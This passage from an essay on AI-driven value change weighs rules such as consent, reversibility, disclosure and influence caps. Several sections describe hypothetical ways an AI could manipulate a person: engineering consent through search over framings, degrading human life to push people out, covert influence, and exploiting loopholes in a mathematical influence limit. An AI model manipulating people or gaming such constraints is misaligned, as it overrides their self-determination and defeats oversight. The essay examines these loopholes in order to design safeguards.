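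Some changes to a person's values are dangerous to stop halfway. Another commenter compares them to crossing a hanging bridge, and thinks they can be acceptable if both the present person and a wiser version of her would endorse them. Ammann sees the appeal of this but doubts that there is a single wiser version, or that anyone could know what that version would accept. She admits that insisting on legitimacy would rule out some improvements, such as pressing a button that magically made everyone peaceful, unless the process somehow respected each person's self-determination. She would rather miss such improvements than risk what might happen if AI systems could ignore legitimacy.

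### Consent

The most obvious rule is that an AI may change a person's values only if she agrees. This protects Ana as long as she says no.

*Friendship is Optimal* (2012), a novella by the pseudonymous writer Iceman, shows what an AI might do with such a rule. Its AI, CelestAI, runs an online game based on My Little Pony and aims to satisfy people's values through friendship and ponies. It can do this best by uploading people into the game, but its creator has programmed it not to upload anyone without their permission. It knows its players extremely well, so it finds the argument or temptation that will get each of them to agree. As more people leave, life outside the game gets worse, which makes the remaining people easier to persuade.

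The story is fiction, but the problem follows from the design of an optimising AI, which can bring about a "yes" like any other result. Suppose the AI could put an offer to Ana in 1,000 ways, and she would refuse 990 of them. If it searches for one of the other ten, her agreement reflects the search more than what she wants.

One remedy is to ensure that the system asking for consent gains nothing from a "yes". Hospitals similarly keep the doctors treating a dying patient separate from the transplant team. Another remedy is to count Ana's consent only if she would also give it when someone presented the offer differently. Neither remedy helps if the AI has already changed her values, or made her human life so bad that she would accept almost any way out.

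### Approval by the earlier self

A stricter rule requires Ana to agree to the procedure and also approve, in advance, of the values she would end up with. She might impulsively sign up for an upgrade, but the AI couldn't go ahead if the upgrade would end her love for her sister and she wouldn't want that.

Applied strictly, this rule might have stopped Daniel from learning to love jazz, because he couldn't fully appreciate it beforehand. Callard's account of aspiration suggests a way to allow his change. She thinks people can act on "proleptic" reasons, which rest on a partial and indirect grasp of something's value. Daniel's suspicion that he was missing something was such a reason. Ben may have a similar inkling about posthuman life, but Ana may not.

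The philosopher Peter Suber considered similar changes in a 2002 essay about machines that can rewrite their own code. One machine looks for the secret of joy and ends up preferring tranquillity, as some Greek sages did, which Suber counts as learning. Another tries to become less narcissistic and ends up willing to use violence for its own ends, which Suber treats as a risk of deep self-modification.

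A commenter objects that Suber may just be approving of tranquillity and disapproving of violence. If so, he is judging the results, which a test of legitimacy is supposed to avoid. The second example survives this objection, because the machine wanted to become more considerate and failed by its own standard. The first is harder to defend, because preferring tranquillity counts as learning if the machine wanted joy as part of living well, but not if it wanted joy for its own sake and then stopped wanting it.

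An AI could also get around the rule by choosing which earlier self to ask. It could spend ten years weakening Ana's wish to remain human and then ask for her approval at 50. We could prevent this by relying on a statement she made at 40, before the AI had much influence on her, but that might hold her to views she had good reasons to give up.

### Small steps

Blackford recommends moderate steps and pauses, which make mistakes easier to correct, but limiting the size of each step doesn't limit how much a person can eventually change.

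Suppose Ana's love for her sister stands at 100, and each upgrade lowers it by 3. She would accept a loss of up to 5 from any one upgrade, but would refuse anything that brought her love below 80. After thirty upgrades, it stands at 10. Each loss was within her limit for a single upgrade, but together they lowered her love far below the minimum she had set.

She could instead measure the total loss from the start. Six upgrades would bring her to 82, and she would have to refuse the seventh, which would bring her to 79. But by then she might think 80 had been an arbitrary limit. The AI could make this more likely by starting with upgrades that made her less concerned about keeping old promises to herself. So she would still need a friend who wasn't changing to hold her to the limit.

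A limit on how much a person's values may change in total would also be wrong for ordinary life. Many people at 60 no longer care about things that mattered a lot to them at 20, and nobody should have prevented that change. The limit makes sense only for changes that the AI causes, which are hard to separate from the rest.

### Reversibility

Ana would risk less by trying a change if she could undo it. But this offers little protection if only posthuman Ana can decide to undo the change, because posthuman Ana would rate going back at 1.

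A better arrangement would work like the screen settings in Windows XP, which returned to the old resolution after a few seconds unless the user confirmed the new one, in case she could no longer see the screen. Even this wouldn't be enough for Ana, since her posthuman self would confirm the change at once. She would have to be changed back whether or not she confirmed, as in a temporary trial.

One of Suber's readers proposed strict rules of this kind for changes to himself. He would make only fully reversible changes, have an outside mechanism undo each one after a short time, and then review the evidence. He would also keep copies of his earlier selves and let them veto further changes. But he soon saw that a changed self could defeat the vetoes by proposing one harmless-looking change after another until newer copies outnumbered the older ones, and then erasing them all.

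Reversal can't restore everything. If Ana changed back after twenty years, the AI might restore her love for her sister, but not the years they would have spent together.

### No covert influence

Under this rule, an AI would have to tell Ana when it was trying to change her values and how. It couldn't use a companion program to weaken her attachment to ordinary things while pretending only to keep her company.

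Disclosure protects people well against flattery, which tends to fail once they recognise it. It protects them much less against methods that work even when people know about them. Elsa's cult could give every recruit an accurate leaflet about its drugs, and the drugs would still work.

It is also unclear how much an AI should disclose. If it can predict Ana's reaction to every sentence, each choice of words may influence her a little. A full account of these choices would be too long to read, so the AI would have to decide which ones were important enough to include.

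### Can Ana still refuse when most people have changed?

Finally, the rules could protect the option to stay human. This would prevent an employer from requiring an implant, or an AI from making human life worse so that Ana would leave it.

Other people can weaken this option without meaning to. Suppose that Ana rates human life at 10, but her rating falls by one point for every tenth of the population that becomes posthuman, because fewer people share her way of life and fewer businesses cater for it. When 80% of people have changed, she rates human life at 2, the same as posthuman life. If any more people change, she would rather change too. Nobody has threatened or deceived her, and each of the others had a right to choose.

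Some of these losses are nobody's fault, since Ana's friends aren't obliged to stay human to keep her company. But society could prevent other losses by training doctors to treat human bodies, keeping jobs open to people without implants and publishing laws in language that humans can read. Some governments similarly require shops to accept cash, because the right to pay in cash is worth little if nobody accepts it. If such measures halved Ana's losses, she would still rate human life at 5 after everyone else had changed, and she would stay human.

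The option to remain human has to be decent as well as available. Posthumans would have to pay for services that few people used, and they might be tempted to provide only the minimum. An AI could keep one poor village open to humans and claim that anyone who wished could still live as before.

The table shows what each of the six rules would permit if it were the only rule and the AI followed it literally. It assumes the AI works in small, reversible steps and hides its influence only where noted.

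| Rule | Change Ana while she objects | Secretly weaken her wish, then ask | Openly make human life worse, then ask | Offer thirty upgrades, each welcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consent to each upgrade | Forbidden | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Approval by Ana as she was at the start | Forbidden | Forbidden | Allowed | Forbidden |
| Small steps | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Reversibility | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
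| No covert influence | Allowed | Forbidden | Allowed | Allowed |
| Protected option to stay human | Forbidden | Allowed | Forbidden | Allowed |

Requiring small steps and reversibility would limit the damage from mistakes but wouldn't forbid any of these methods. Requiring the earlier self's approval and a protected option would together forbid all four. Ana would still need the right to consent, because a person can approve of a result without permitting someone else to bring it about, just as a man may want to be fitter without wanting anyone to force him to run.

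### Choices too dangerous to offer

All these rules assume that the AI may at least make Ana an offer. Yudkowsky has argued that a benevolent AI might do better to withhold some offers. He discusses John C. Wright's novel *The Golden Age*, in which superintelligent machines readily help people alter their minds. In the novel, one moment of weakness can ruin someone, so people have to be strong all the time.

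Ana could face the same danger. Suppose her AI offers her posthuman life every day, and each time there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that she is tired or unhappy enough to accept. Over forty years, the chance that she accepts at least once is about 77%. If the AI asked only once a year, the chance would be about 0.4%. If her first "yes" led to an irreversible change, the AI could therefore make that change much more likely by asking more often, even if every offer were honest.

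Yudkowsky's solution is to let people take dangerous powers only through their own efforts. Someone who wanted to alter her brain would have to study neuroscience and build the tools herself. For the most dangerous changes, she might even have to make the scientific discoveries without a textbook. He hopes that people who had become clever enough to make such changes would also see why they shouldn't.

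His readers objected that being able to recreate a power is weak evidence that someone will use it well, and that people without textbooks can't learn from one another's mistakes. Someone may also know how to change her brain without knowing how to repair it. One reader would instead make people spend a long time on the choice, such as ten continuous hours, without changing their minds. This seems better because it guards against moments of weakness without making anyone repeat dangerous experiments. Ana could also tell the AI to stop asking.

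Suber gives another reason for caution. He expects humans to get precise tools for altering the brain long before they understand what to do with them, because manipulating parts of a brain is easier than understanding one.

Yudkowsky also asks whether people are wise to second-guess a superintelligence that cares about them. If its intelligence and care were a good reason to defer to it, they would seem to be an equally good reason to let it change Ana by force. But an AI needs much less justification to withhold an offer from Ana, who is content as she is, than to force a change on her. Ben would have a real complaint if it withheld the offer from him, though a delay would wrong him less than a permanent refusal.

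People in Wright's novel can also protect themselves with a "Werewolf Contract", which appoints someone to keep them, by force if necessary, from addictions and other harmful changes to their minds. A commenter, James Miller, defends such contracts. Yudkowsky asks what gives a past self the right to coerce a future one, and whether a Christian could sign a contract allowing the Church to convert her back if she lost her faith. Miller replies that he wants protection against temporary lapses in rationality. On that basis, Ana's sister could reasonably hold her to a waiting period if she said yes on a bad day. But posthuman Ana wouldn't be having a temporary lapse, so such a contract would be a poor reason to change her back by force.

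### Three recent proposals

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue that AI systems should follow standards suited to their roles instead of trying to match people's preferences. They distinguish learning from "genuine" value change, which doesn't leave a person better informed. A good assistant would recognise that some options may not be comparable and wouldn't pretend to know which was better. It would let a person's values develop through exploration, reflection, choice or even drift, without manipulating or restricting them. It would tell Ana about the forecast of a 50 and leave the decision to her. But applying this standard requires a clear account of what counts as manipulation, and for that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues refer to Ammann's work.

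They want the people affected to negotiate these standards. If people can't agree, developers could use norms that those people would hypothetically accept, or let each person use a separate system where this hardly affects anyone else. Ana and Ben could probably agree that no AI may change an adult without permission, because the rule also protects Ben from an AI that would make him content with human life. They might find it harder to agree on who should pay for human hospitals.

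Bargaining could also fail Ana if most people became posthuman and needed nothing from the remaining humans. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues favour a stronger idea of fairness, which requires people to be able to justify the standards to everyone affected, on grounds that nobody could reasonably reject. This would give Ana a claim even if she had nothing to trade.

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, try to put limits on influence into mathematical form. They describe preferences as layered, from short-term wants and practical goals to identity and abstract values. Their AI would try to improve a person's well-being within five limits:

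- It must not create too much conflict between these layers.
- The person must not be too dissatisfied with the outcome when she looks back at the end.
- It must not move her preferences too far from a baseline.
- It must not increase factual errors in the beliefs that shape her preferences.
- When it is unsure what she wants, it should favour keeping her options open.

The limit on dissatisfaction wouldn't protect Ana, because posthuman Ana would be content. The AI could also reduce conflict between her layers by removing her wish to remain human. Even the preference for open options could favour the change if posthumans could do far more than humans, although irreversibility would count against the change. Ana's protection would therefore depend mainly on the limit on influence.

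Kanwal and Tran measure influence by comparing the preferences a person would be expected to have under the AI's policy with those she would have under a baseline policy. At each time *t*:

gap(*t*) = distance between her expected preferences with the AI and her expected preferences under the baseline

Kanwal and Tran cap both the gap between a person's values and their baseline at any one time and the sum of those gaps over the whole period. If Ana's love for her sister would stay at 100 under the baseline and the gap had to stay below 20, the AI could give her only six of the thirty upgrades, so the cap stops the chain of small steps. Kanwal and Tran describe this cap as a limit on the speed of change, but their formula limits distance, so the AI could make nearly all the permitted change in one day.

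The formula compares averages, which leaves a loophole. Suppose an AI's action was equally likely to raise or lower Ana's love for her sister by 50. Her expected love would still be 100, so the gap would be zero, even though the AI was certain to change her a great deal. Comparing the full range of possible results would close the loophole.

Choosing a baseline is harder. If the baseline is whatever would happen without the AI, it includes pressure from Ana's friends and employer, so an AI that helped her resist might break the limit. The natural shifts objective has the same weakness. Kanwal and Tran accept that the right baseline depends on the situation. For an AI tutor, it might be what a human tutor would do. They also say that a baseline of no intervention fails when someone is already on a path of addiction or violence, and they leave open how large the limits should be.

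*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) proposes that AI systems and institutions use "thick models of value", which represent why people care about things and how their values fit together, as well as what they choose. If two women keep choosing work over their families, one out of ambition and the other under pressure, a record of their choices doesn't show the difference. Thick models should help to distinguish a change that someone would endorse after reflection from one caused by manipulation or outside pressure.

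One proposed test is whether a new value improves on an old one from the person's own point of view. The new value might correct an error, fill a gap, or explain how two conflicting values fit together. For example, someone torn between honesty and tact might come to value respect for the people she talks to, and could use that to decide when each should come first. Suppose Ana values supporting her sister and realises that this includes staying healthy enough to look after her. Valuing her own health fills a gap in the old value, and might lead her to accept an anti-ageing drug. If she came to value only the most stimulating company available, she would have replaced the old value instead of improving it.

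Unlike a limit on the size of steps, this test depends on what happens to Ana's reasons at each step. But a persuasive AI could probably describe almost any replacement as filling a gap. Edelman and colleagues list how to tell real moral assistance from subtle manipulation among the open research questions.

They also describe a method, developed by Klingefjord and colleagues, for asking many people which changes in values are improvements. A language model interviews people about what they would pay attention to in a difficult case, such as how ChatGPT should help a Christian girl who is considering an abortion. Participants then judge whether someone who moved from one value to another would become wiser. In a representative sample of Americans, 89% thought the process and its result were fair, even if their own value didn't win. This method could help a society choose how its chatbots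 give advice, but it would be a poor way to decide whether to change Ana, because she would have the right to refuse even if a majority thought posthuman values wiser.

### Rules already in force

AI developers have written some of these ideas into the documents that guide their models. The January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models tells Claude not to influence people by exploiting psychological weaknesses or bypassing their rational agency. It treats influence that Claude wouldn't be comfortable disclosing as a warning sign, and accepts reliance on Claude that a person would endorse on reflection. The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec tell its models not to pursue their own agenda by steering users, whether through psychological manipulation or by concealing relevant facts.

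These documents would clearly count against secretly weakening Ana's wish. They give less guidance on a companion that Ana has asked to help her grow, and that changes her over ten years without hiding anything. Edelman and colleagues object more generally that a model has to interpret principles written in ordinary language afresh in each situation. For example, an instruction to be helpful doesn't settle whether the model should give a student the answers to a take-home exam when asked. Companies can also revise their own documents.

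Governments have begun to address technology that acts on the brain. In November 2025, UNESCO's member states adopted a recommendation on the ethics of neurotechnology. It calls for informed consent and for protecting mental privacy and freedom of thought, and it warns against using the technology to monitor employees' productivity. The recommendation isn't legally binding, so it would help Ana against her employer only if her country turned it into law.

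Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act, which is binding, has prohibited AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour. The ban applies only if the techniques appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision, lead them to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made, and cause significant harm or are reasonably likely to. A company that had secretly weakened Ana's wish to remain human could dispute the harm condition, and posthuman Ana might testify that she wasn't harmed.
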